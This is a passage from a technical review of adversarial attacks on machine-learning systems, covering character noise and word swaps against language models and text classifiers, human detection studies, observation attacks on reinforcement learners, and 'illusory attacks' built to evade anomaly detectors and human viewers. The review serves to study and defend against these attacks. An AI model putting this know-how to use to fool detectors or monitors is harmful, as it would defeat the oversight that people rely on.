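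How visible noise is to people is a poor predictor of how much it harms a model. Qwen3-30B got 67.1% of its answers right when a single kind of invisible character was repeated throughout, but only 2.2% when the characters were a random mixture of 256 invisible kinds. Visible asterisks did about as much damage as the mixture.

Larger models did consistently better than smaller ones of the same family, so the leading models of late 2026 probably cope better still. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models often recognise a look-alike and restore the ordinary character, but miss some that people read easily. Older software still copes badly. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 20% of the characters reduced the share of machine-written text caught by a RoBERTa-based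 detector from 100% to 59%.

### A test with 378 readers

A changed word is always visible, so an attack that swaps words depends on readers not finding the result odd. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested this with 378 adults. They recruited 178 through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and the rest through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Of the participants, 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 used it at a professional level and 59 had a limited command of it.

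The altered texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, produced by nine attacks with their standard settings. Each text had fooled a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. BAE, BERTAttack and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit the context. FGA, IGA and PSO repeatedly improve versions of a text by evolutionary search, and Kuleshov, PWWS and TextFooler use greedy search.

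Each participant first saw five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones. For each review, they judged whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear its meaning was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered reviews, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick that many words they thought were changed. Finally, they compared these four with the originals and judged whether the changes had added errors or altered the meaning.

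Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews, but also 21.43% of the originals. The results varied a lot between attacks:

| Attack | Suspected | Changed words found | Given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.6% | 35.1% | 55.4% |
| BERTAttack | 63.9% | 30.3% | 71.1% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 45.4% | 55.4% |
| FGA | 46.5% | 47.5% | 84.2% |
| IGA | 59.1% | 53.2% | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 57.6% | 86.8% |
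| PSO | 68.5% | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 50.3% | 74.8% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 45.0% | 85.9% |
| All attacks | 60.3% | 45.3% | 71.9% |
| Unaltered reviews | 21.4% | | 88.8% |

BAE drew less suspicion than most of the other attacks, but readers agreed with the original label of its texts only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Many of its reviews looked genuine but expressed a different opinion from the original, so the classifier was arguably right to change its answer. Kuleshov's attack preserved the opinion, but its wording looked wrong.

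Participants marked changed words only in reviews they already suspected, so they found roughly 27% of the changed words in all the altered reviews. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%. If a quarter of a review's words were changed, someone who picked words at random would find about a quarter of them.

Half of the reviews in the first part were unaltered, which puts participants' overall accuracy at about 69%. This is close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues' judges achieved on TextFooler's usual output. Those judges' accuracy was 58.8% when TextFooler ran under tighter limits.

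#### The number of changed words

Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the altered reviews by the share of words changed, in steps of 5% up to 40%. The more words an attack changed, the more often readers suspected the review, the less clear they found it, and the further its meaning seemed from the original. The amount of change did not significantly affect whether readers gave the original label or what share of the changed words they found.

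The overall figure of 60% therefore depends on the mix of lightly and heavily changed reviews. About 27% of the judgements in the first part concerned reviews with 35% to 40% of their words changed, and only 7% concerned reviews with at most 5% changed. An attack allowed to change only a few words would probably arouse less suspicion. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which may partly explain why FGA has the lowest figure in the table.

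Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar does not explain readers' suspicion, but they may have read the answers to their grammar question the wrong way round. They report that readers suspected 44.6% of the reviews in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. However, the questionnaire asked whether a review *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Their other data also suggest a reversal. By their reading, CLARE's reviews had errors most often (53.8%) and BERTAttack's least often (23.7%). But when readers also saw the originals and said whether the attack had added errors, CLARE had the lowest share (16.4%) and BERTAttack the highest (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation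 of about −0.9. If the answers are reversed, bad grammar makes readers suspicious, as one would expect.

### When the reader can see the original

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, measured what they call *adversarial closeness*. They showed judges the original and altered texts together, with the changed words in colour, and asked how close the two were, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Closeness ratings can differ from ratings of how suspicious a text seems, since a text can read naturally and still say something different from the original.

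TextFooler produced all the altered texts. On 1,800 customer reviews from the website Trustpilot, judges gave the pairs an average rating of 2.82 and rated fewer than 10% of them as very close. On 603 film reviews, their average rating was 2.94.

Tonni and colleagues suspected that three kinds of change seem especially odd to readers:

| Kind of change | Example | Reviews affected | Average rating |
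|---|---|---|---|
| Altered name | "china" (the country) to "porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 |
| Wrong form of a word | "technical" to "technician" | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | "bill" to "lois" (French for "laws") | 22 | 2.78 |
| All reviews | | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Only altered names had a statistically significant effect on ratings. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. With just 22 reviews, the test could easily have missed an effect of foreign words.

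They then added a rule against each kind of change and reran TextFooler on the 449 Trustpilot reviews with ratings of 4 or 5. In a new round of ratings, 247 of the new versions got lower (better) ratings than the old ones. Keeping the better version of each review lowered the average rating for all 1,800 reviews from 2.82 to 2.54.

This probably overstates how much the rules helped. By Tonni and colleagues' counts, at most 191 of the 449 reviews contained any of the three kinds of change, so at least 56 must have improved for some other reason. They may have improved because spelling and capitals were automatically corrected before the new attack, or by chance. When three judges rated the same pair, they all agreed only 7% of the time, and a review that got an unusually bad rating the first time will often get a better one the second time, even if nothing has changed. Keeping only the improvements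 also means the average cannot get worse. Rating the unchanged texts a second time would have shown how much of the gain was due to chance. The evidence for leaving names alone is reasonably good, but the evidence for the other two rules is weak.

### Hurried readers and programs

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) notes that research on what people perceive in altered text remains limited. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that a program might have replaced some words, and half of the reviews in the first part of their experiment were altered. Most readers get no such warning, and someone skimming reviews before booking a hotel would probably notice less. Even careful readers miss small things. In Eger and colleagues' experiment, people made at least one mistake when copying more than a quarter of the *unaltered* sentences.

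False alarms become a serious problem when altered texts are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews are altered and that a moderator is as suspicious as the average participant. The moderator would flag 60 of the altered reviews, but also about 2,120 genuine ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged reviews would be altered. Suspicion is therefore of little use when the reader cannot check the text against an original, and an attacker may not mind causing it.

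False alarms also affect how strict a limit on suspicion can sensibly be. Morris and colleagues propose accepting an altered text if no more than a set share of judges call it computer-altered. A limit well below 21% would also reject many unaltered texts.

Suspicion also varied with language skill, though it did not rise steadily with it. Participants with professional English suspected 64.6% of the altered reviews, native speakers 57.0% and those with limited English 54.8%.

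By comparing stored texts, a program can distinguish any two different character sequences, even if they look identical to a person. Even without the original, a simple rule can flag a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, so software can easily find the changes that are hardest for people to see. Such a rule can't detect a well-chosen synonym, because the synonym consists of ordinary letters.

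## Limits on attacks that unfold over time

A program that controls a lift alternates between receiving a reading and sending a command. One false reading can lead to a wrong command, which affects what happens afterwards. But the readings have to be consistent with each other, so a defender can catch tampering that no single reading would reveal.

Researchers describe such a system as a *decision process*. At each step the system is in a state, such as the lift's actual floor. The program receives an observation, such as the floor sensor's reading, and chooses an action. It then earns a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The program's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one run from start to finish is an *episode*. In an *observation attack*, the adversary changes the readings but not the lift's actual position.

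There are three main ways to limit this adversary:

| Limit | Example for the lift | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | Each reading may be off by at most one floor | A false reading at every step |
| For the whole episode | At most three readings may be false | A reading of floor 18 when the lift is at floor 2 |
| On statistical detectability | The sequence of readings must be about as probable as in normal service | Large errors at every step, if the readings fit together |

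A limit at every step is appropriate for an attacker whose equipment can only shift a signal slightly. If each change uses up resources or risks exposure, a budget for the whole episode is appropriate instead. The attacker can then wait for the moment when a false reading does the most harm.

### The attacker's own decision process

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form for the limit at each step. When the true state is s and the true reading is o, the attacker may show any reading in a *feasible set* B(s, o). If the set contains only o, the attacker cannot change the reading at that step. A band and a list of replacements below a certain cost are both special cases. The set can also depend on location, for example if the attacker can reach the sensor only on floors without cameras.

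Suppose that the program's policy is fixed and uses only the current reading. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The attacker sees the true state s and the true reading o.
2. The attacker picks a reading o′ from B(s, o).
3. The program responds to o′ with action a, which has probability π(a|o′).
4. The program earns the reward r(s, a), the system moves to a new state s′, and the sensor produces a new reading o″.

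To the attacker, the program is one more source of chance, like a motor that sometimes stalls. The pair (s, o) contains everything the attacker needs to know, because nothing earlier affects what happens next. The attacker therefore faces a decision process too. Its states are the pairs (s, o), its actions are the allowed readings, and its reward is the harm done. If W(s, o) is the greatest total harm that the attacker can still cause from (s, o), then

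$$W(s,o)=\max_{o'\in B(s,o)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid o')\Big[-r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',\,o''}P(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o''\mid s')\,W(s',o'')\Big]$$

Here P gives the probabilities of the next state, and O gives those of the next reading. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Standard planning algorithms solve this equation in time polynomial in the size of the original process. An attacker who doesn't know P or π can learn a good attack by repeatedly attacking the program through trial and error. If the program stores past readings, its memory becomes part of the attacker's state. McMahan and colleagues also cover attackers who change the system's real state, the program's actions or its rewards. They divide each step into four smaller ones so that the attacker can intervene at each.

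Rahmani and colleagues' sensor problem was NP-hard because their attacker had to fix one set of replacements for the whole run. The problem is easier to solve when the attacker sees the true state and can choose new replacements at every step.

An episode budget fits into the same scheme if the attacker's state also includes the remaining budget b. A replacement that uses c of the budget leaves b − c. With a cap of three false readings, b can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the process becomes only four times as large. A limit on statistical detectability doesn't fit, because it depends on how often the attacker shows each whole sequence of readings, including sequences that didn't occur in this episode.

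McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a robot that had 20 steps to cross a 10 by 10 grid. The robot earned a point for reaching the goal and for each further step there, and lost 20 points whenever it entered a cell of lava. Its best route earned 3 points. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored areas, but could show the robot any reading there. The best observation attack lowered the robot's total from 3 to −100.

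### Computing a defence

The defender must choose a policy first, knowing that the attacker will then pick the best response. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the attacker can change observations, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. This remains true if the policy may use only the current observation.

Their proof uses an attacker who has no choice, because each feasible set contains a single reading. Many states may share that reading. On a map, for instance, the attacker might always have to report the robot's column and hide its row. The program must then find a good policy from incomplete readings, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the missing information, so shrinking the feasible sets does not by itself make a defence easier to compute.

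The hardness result does not apply when the program always sees the true state. The attacker may still change actions, rewards or the real state, but the two sides take turns with nothing hidden. If the episode has a fixed length, the defender can work backwards from the last step. For each action, the defender finds the attacker's best response, then picks the action with the best outcome and uses these results to solve the step before. This takes polynomial time if only finitely many rewards are possible or the attacker can't change the rewards. For episodes without a fixed length, McMahan and colleagues have a similar result if the attacker's only aim is to harm the program.

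These results do not cover observation attacks, but knowing the feasible sets can help against them. On the grid, a robot that knew where the attacker could act took an equally short route between the two unmonitored areas and still earned its 3 points.

### Plausible readings in an impossible order

Suppose that a lift's true readings are 4, 5, 6, 6, 5, 4, and that the attacker may change each by at most one floor. One allowed version is

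4, 6, 5, 7, 5, 4

Every reading here is ordinary and close to the true floor. But a lift that can move only one floor between readings cannot have gone from 4 to 6, 5 to 7 or 7 to 5.

The limit of one floor allows 3⁶ = 729 sequences, but only 88 contain no impossible jump. If the program also checks the readings against its own commands, and the lift always carries those commands out, only three sequences remain possible. These are the true sequence and the two in which every reading is one floor too high or one floor too low. If the program also has a record of where the lift started, the attacker can't change any reading without being detected.

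An attacker can again avoid detection if the lift behaves randomly. Suppose the lift randomly ignores 10% of commands and stays where it is. The attacker can disconnect the real sensor and show readings from a simulated lift that receives the same commands and randomly ignores 10% of them too, independently of the real lift. Every sequence of readings is then exactly as probable as in normal service, so no test on the readings and commands can detect the attack. Yet after ten commands to go up, the displayed floor is wrong 69% of the time.

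If the imaginary lift stalls too often, the evidence builds up. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$$

P(τ) is the probability of an outcome τ in normal service and Q(τ) its probability under attack. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the imaginary lift stalls on 20% of commands, it is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.037 per command, and it adds up over time. A simple defence is to count the stalls:

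| Commands | Total divergence | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 4 stalls | 1.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 17 stalls | 2.1% | 81% |

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use this divergence as the limit itself. Let τ be the whole sequence of observations and actions in an episode, P its normal distribution, and Q_ν its distribution when the attacker uses strategy ν. The attacker solves

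$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\text{total reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(P\,\|\,Q_\nu)\le\epsilon$$

For a given ε, a detector that never raises a false alarm can catch at most a share 1 − e^(−ε) of attacked episodes, which is 9.5% for ε = 0.1. If every altered episode contained an impossible jump, normal sequences would have probability zero under attack and the divergence would be infinite. Divergences from independent episodes add up, so with ε = 0.1 the total over 50 episodes can reach 5, and the maximum chance of detecting the attack from all 50 together rises above 99%. Only an attack with ε = 0, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call a *perfect illusory attack*, remains undetectable no matter how many episodes the defender observes.

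The smallest example from Franzmeyer and colleagues has a single step. The system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3, and the program must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state does the most damage, but the program is then told state 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The perfect attack always misreports state 1 but misreports state 2 only half of the time, so the program is told state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Suppose the right action earns 2 points in state 1 and half a point in state 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. The program then averages 1 point without an attacker, 0 when every report is false, and 1/6 under the perfect attack, which match the averages in their paper.

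#### Training the attacker

For larger tasks, the attacker learns by trial and error. The method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price λ, and alternates between two updates:

$$\nu\leftarrow\arg\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_\nu[\text{total reward}]+\lambda\big(D-\epsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(D-\epsilon)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises when D exceeds ε, meaning the attack is too easy to detect, and falls when D is below ε. The step size α sets how fast the weight changes. (The formula in the paper subtracts the penalty, which would reward conspicuous attacks, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.) With a fixed weight, as in the text attack GBDA, nothing would push the attack back towards a stated limit.

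The divergence over whole episodes is too hard to compute for complex systems, so Franzmeyer and colleagues penalised a simpler quantity. They used the known physics to predict each observation from the previous one shown to the program and the program's action. The penalty was the squared distance between this prediction and the observation the attacker showed, averaged over the last 50 steps. They also adjusted ε on each task to the sensitivity of the detector they later used in the tests. The trained attacks therefore have no guaranteed bound on the true divergence, and a different detector might catch more of them.

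The perfect attacks needed no training. In all four test tasks, the starting positions are spread symmetrically around a central point. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting position, then simulates an imaginary system from there, using the program's real actions. In the task where the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the attacker shows it an imaginary pole, which it balances while the real one falls over.

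#### Results against a detector

The detector uses a model of normal behaviour to score how unusual each step is, and raises an alarm when the scores build up. Franzmeyer and colleagues set it to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. They compared the illusory attacks with an earlier attack, SA-MDP, that limits only the size of each change. With the observations rescaled, SA-MDP and the trained illusory attack could both change each observation by a distance of up to 0.2. The table gives the program's average score, followed by the share of episodes that raised an alarm:

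| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Illusory, trained | Illusory, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopping robot | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| Running robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

Avoiding detection barely reduced the damage the attacker could do on the cart, but reduced it a lot on the hopping robot, where the perfect attack lowered the score by only 29%. On the pendulum, the perfect attack did more damage than the trained one, perhaps because its size limit was 1 instead of 0.2.

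Even when SA-MDP's changes were shrunk to a budget of 0.05, the detector still caught it in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. The changes were small but did not follow the physics.

The trained attack on the running robot raised no alarms, although 3.1% of normal episodes did. Its observations may have been too regular, since training rewarded the attacker for closely matching the predicted physics. A detector that also flagged unusually regular behaviour might catch the attack.

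#### Results with human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues also recruited ten graduate students who had not been told the purpose of the study. The students watched a video of the normal pendulum and the normal cart, then 42 short clips. For each clip, they judged whether the system was the same as in the introduction. These are the shares of clips that they called different:

| Clips | Pendulum | Cart | Both |
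|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP, another attack with only a size limit | | 83.3% | 83.3% |

People noticed the ordinary attacks but did not measurably detect the illusory ones. The percentages correspond to 37 of 108 judgements for unaltered clips and 35 of 108 for illusory attacks. With so few judgements, the study could have missed a real difference of about ten percentage points. The cart clips were only ten frames long, and attacks might have been easier to spot in longer ones. The attacker in the videos also had an additional penalty on large changes, so the attack from the detector tests might have been easier to spot.

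All of this assumes that the program doesn't see its rewards during the attack, because falling scores would reveal it. The attacker must also control every observation, because one trustworthy second sensor on the cart would show that the real pole had fallen. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the observation channels as well as building better detectors.

### A price on each corrupted reading

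Caballero and colleagues study an attacker who alters a complete recording before someone analyses it. The analyst uses a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a system moves between hidden states and that each state produces readings with certain probabilities. The analyst then infers which states the system was probably in from the readings.

The attacker's choices are variables z(t, k), which equal 1 if the attacker tries to insert reading k at time t and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of them is 1 at each time, and choosing the true reading means leaving it alone. An attempt can fail. A random variable ρ(t, k) is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the true reading stays in place. The attacker doesn't know the model's exact probabilities either, and averages over a range of possible values. The objective is

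$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}\Big[w_1 f_1-w_2\sum_t\sum_{k\neq x_t}z_{t,k}\Big]$$

where x_t is the true reading at time t and f₁ measures how well the analyst's conclusion suits the attacker. The second term charges w₂ for each attempted change, as a stand-in for the risk of discovery. There is no hard budget, so the number of changes depends on how much the attacker has to gain.

One of their test models has three hidden states and six possible readings. The recording is 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, and the attacker wants the analyst to believe that the system was in state 1 at the third step. The true third reading, 6, is rare in state 1:

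| Hidden state | Probability of reading 1 | Probability of reading 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.699 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With the true recording, the model gives state 2 a probability of 0.95 at that step and state 1 almost none. Changing the 6 to a 1 raises the probability of state 1 to 0.82. Attempts succeed 95% of the time, so the average probability of state 1 after an attempt is 0.78.

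If each attempt carries a penalty of 1, this change is worthwhile once w₁ exceeds about 1.3. Replacing the fourth reading with a 1 as well raises the average only from 0.78 to 0.91, so the second change is worthwhile only when w₁ is above about 8. Caballero and colleagues also found, in all their test problems, that the attack stays the same over a range of weights, then suddenly includes another reading.

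The charge does not depend on whether the new readings fit together. The model assigns the recording with one change about an eighth of the original's probability. A difference that size is hardly alarming in a single recording, but a defender with many recordings could check how probable they are on average, as in the test for stalls.

Most changes do little damage, so the attacker has to choose carefully. Caballero and colleagues tried every possible attack on the small model. Altering more readings typically did more damage, but the results also varied more, so an attacker who altered many readings blindly could still fail.

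Caballero and colleagues' larger case is a model with a 300-word vocabulary that labels each word in a 30-word text with one of 29 parts of speech. The attacker wanted the model to label the text's fifth word, "six" in the phrase "countries six party talks", as a singular proper noun. After two and a half hours of searching on an ordinary computer, the best attack changed only that word, to "u.s.", which raised the probability of the desired label by 0.77. Across ten runs, the attacks altered 13% of the words on average. When the researchers penalized changes ten times as heavily relative to the gain, the attacks left the text essentially unaltered.

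They compare the result to adversarial images, but "u.s." is a proper noun, so the model labelled the altered text correctly. The example shows that the search works, but not that a small change made the model err.

### Attacks during training

An attacker can also interfere earlier, while a program is still learning how its surroundings behave. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a country that sends drones to find out whether a rival has a strong air defence. The rival tosses a coin to decide whether to put up a strong defence against the drones, borrowing one if necessary. The response to the drones then gives no information about whether the rival has a strong defence of its own, even to someone who knows about the coin toss.

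In general, let X be the true rules by which the system moves between states, and Y the rules that the program learns from the corrupted training. As with the always-wrong sounds in Zhang and Zhu's tiger problem, a program could undo a fixed swap that it knew about. The attacker therefore picks Y at random, so as to minimise the *mutual information* I(X; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about X:

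$$\min\ I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(X\to Y)\big]\le B$$

C is the cost of making the program learn Y when X is true. The budget B limits the average of C over many training runs.

Lu and colleagues measure the damage as *regret*, the loss compared with a program that knows the true rules. They prove that if any policy other than the best one for the true rules increases the loss by at least some fixed amount, the regret is at least that amount times the probability of guessing the rules wrongly. This holds for any defence that uses only Y and knowledge of the attacker's strategy.

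One example has three states and two equally likely sets of rules. Making the program learn the second set when the first is true costs 1.5, and the reverse costs 2. If the attacker makes these changes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ respectively, the average cost is 0.75p₁ + p₂. When the attacker chose the probabilities to maximise regret, regret rose with the budget until the budget reached about 0.711, then stayed at 44.3% of the value that the program could have earned without an attack. When the attacker minimised mutual information instead, regret reached the same maximum at a budget of 0.7285.

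The curve levels off because a program given the attacker's strategy can always ignore what it learned and choose the best policy for an even chance of either set, so its regret can't exceed that policy's. With a budget of 0.75, the attacker can show the second set every time, whichever set is true, and reveal nothing. Hiding the rules in this example therefore doesn't require randomness, and tossing a coin each time needs a larger budget of 0.875.

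In another experiment, the attacker corrupts the observations during training by picking one of the six ways to relabel three states and using it for the whole run. The six possible sets of true rules are equally likely and differ only in how the states are labelled, so the relabelled observations follow a possible set of rules, and no test on the states and actions can reveal the change. But in Lu and colleagues' description, the program also records its true rewards, and all nine combinations of state and action in this example earn different amounts. The program could identify the true state at every step by looking up the reward in the table, so the attacker would have to falsify the rewards as well.

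## How attack success changes as limits are tightened

Some published attacks on text succeed more than 90% of the time and others less than 10%, even against the same kind of model. Much of the gap comes from differences in the limits on the attacker. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2020 by running the synonym attack TextFooler twice, once with its original limits and once with limits strict enough that people agreed the altered texts kept their meaning. The target was BERT, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment is still useful for interpreting newer results.

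### Setting the limits from human ratings

Morris and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and dataset. Ten workers saw each original beside its altered version and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70.

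Earlier studies often assessed how similar the original and altered texts were. This makes word-swapping attacks seem better at preserving meaning than they are, because two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things.

To find a better minimum similarity for single-word replacements, Morris and colleagues asked workers whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They plotted the answers against the cosine similarity of the two word vectors and chose a minimum of 0.9. Using that minimum, they generated texts at five minimums for whole-text similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ratings for 100 texts at each. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved.

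The 0.98 similarity score comes from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, whereas TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder. The two networks' scores are not interchangeable, so the meaning of a similarity of 0.98 or more in a newer paper depends on which network produced it.

Morris and colleagues then ran the attack again with both minimums and a grammar checker:

| Dataset | Task | Success with original limits | Success with tighter limits |
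|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | The same, with more varied texts | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR. On Yelp it reached 3.94, just short of the target.

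TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of ten randomly chosen MR reviews, while the version with tighter limits fooled it on one. In one review where only TextFooler succeeded, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which arguably turns a complaint into praise. In the review where both succeeded, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and the stricter version changed the phrase to "clever traits".

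### Which limit did the most

Morris and colleagues also removed one of the three limits at a time and kept the other two. These are the resulting success rates:

| Limit removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimum for whole texts | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
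| Minimum for single words | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for MNLI with all the limits in place, 14.8% and 14.3%.)

The minimum similarity for single-word substitutions reduced attack success by far the most. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though every altered review still had to reach an overall similarity of 0.98. A whole-text threshold restricts long reviews only weakly. On MR, where each text is a single sentence, the whole-text threshold held success to 52.9%.

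The grammar check added almost nothing, but the experiment measured only what each limit adds to the other two. Replacements that pass the 0.9 minimum probably cause few grammatical errors. On its own, the check might have blocked many of TextFooler's usual texts, which are often ungrammatical.

### Why success rates under different limits don't compare

TextFooler's reported lead over GeneticAttack came from its looser limits: it required a similarity of only 0.5 between a word and its replacement, compared with the equivalent of 0.75 for GeneticAttack. To separate the search from the limits, Morris and colleagues attacked 1,000 MR reviews with TextFooler's greedy search and with GeneticAttack's genetic search, which evolves a population of altered texts, under each set of limits:

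| Limits | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 91.1% (77 queries) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
| Tighter limits | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the limits moved it by more than 80. When a paper introduces a new search method together with new limits, a large improvement in the success rate can therefore have little to do with the search.

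A definition from Raina and Gales makes the problem more precise. For each text x, they look for the smallest change that fools the model F:

$$\hat\delta(x)=\min_{x'\in\mathcal A(x),\;F(x')\neq F(x)}G(x,x')$$

Here 𝒜(x) contains the altered texts that the attack's rules for single words permit, and G measures how far an altered text is from the original. With a threshold of ε, a perfect search succeeds on exactly the texts whose smallest successful change is at most ε. Plotting its success rate against ε gives a rising curve, and a published success rate is one point on or below such a curve.

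Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time at ε = 0.4 and another succeeds 20% of the time at ε = 0.05. The attacks could be equally good, with both points on the same curve, or the second could even be better. Comparing them requires running both at the same ε, with the same 𝒜, measure G and number of queries to the model.

### Why some texts resist

Raina and Gales sorted texts by the size of the smallest change that fooled the model. For TextFooler, they measured this change as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and called a text *attackable* if it was below 0.15 and *robust* if it was above 0.35. The 0.15 threshold is still looser than Morris and colleagues' minimum similarities, which correspond to distances of 0.1 for words and 0.02 for whole texts.

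A model's confidence was a weak guide to which texts could be attacked. Raina and Gales trained small networks on the internal text representations of three models to predict which texts would be attackable on all three and on a fourth model, Electra. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that get flagged. On film reviews, the networks scored 0.28 and Electra's own confidence scored 0.10. On tweets sorted by emotion, the scores were 0.44 and 0.30. Some feature of the text beyond the model's uncertainty therefore makes it easy to attack, but even the better predictor made many mistakes.

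The prediction also did not transfer to BAE, which gets its replacement words from a language model. When Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest change each attack needed, the rank correlations between TextFooler and BAE were only 0.03 to 0.17, so a text that barely resists one attack may easily withstand the other.

They think this happens because the attacks permit different replacements. For a given sentence, TextFooler's synonym list may contain no damaging replacement while BAE suggests several, and changing the distance threshold cannot add a missing candidate.

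Four attacks with their default limits each fooled BERT on 64% to 81% of the film reviews it had classified correctly, and at least one of the four succeeded on 96.1%. If the attacks had succeeded independently, only about 0.3% of the reviews would have withstood all four, but 3.9% did, so some texts seem to be harder to attack in general. But most texts that survive a single attack do so because of that attack's particular rules.

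### Two attacks from 2026

Recent work on word swaps often assumes an attacker who sees only the model's chosen label, not its confidence, and can make few queries. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small group of words that keeps the label the same at least 85% of the time when the attack masks random words outside the group. It then replaces words in that group, choosing from each word's 50 nearest neighbours and keeping the whole text as similar as possible to the original.

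With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack had these success rates, with the average share of words changed in brackets:

| Model | Yelp | Yahoo questions | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% (1.0%) | 39.7% (1.9%) | 47.5% (5.9%) |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% (0.6%) | 88.7% (1.0%) | 62.2% (4.8%) |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 16.1% (1.0%) | 93.5% (1.1%) | 44.1% (6.4%) |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 3.9% (1.6%) | 46.2% (1.2%) | 32.1% (6.4%) |

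An MR review has about 18 words and a Yelp review about 133, so a typical success against BERT changed only one word. The two highest rates, for the prompted models on Yahoo questions, are less impressive than they look because those models sorted only 20% to 24% of the unaltered questions into the right one of ten topics, so there were few correct answers for an attack to change. Both models are also very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave quite differently.

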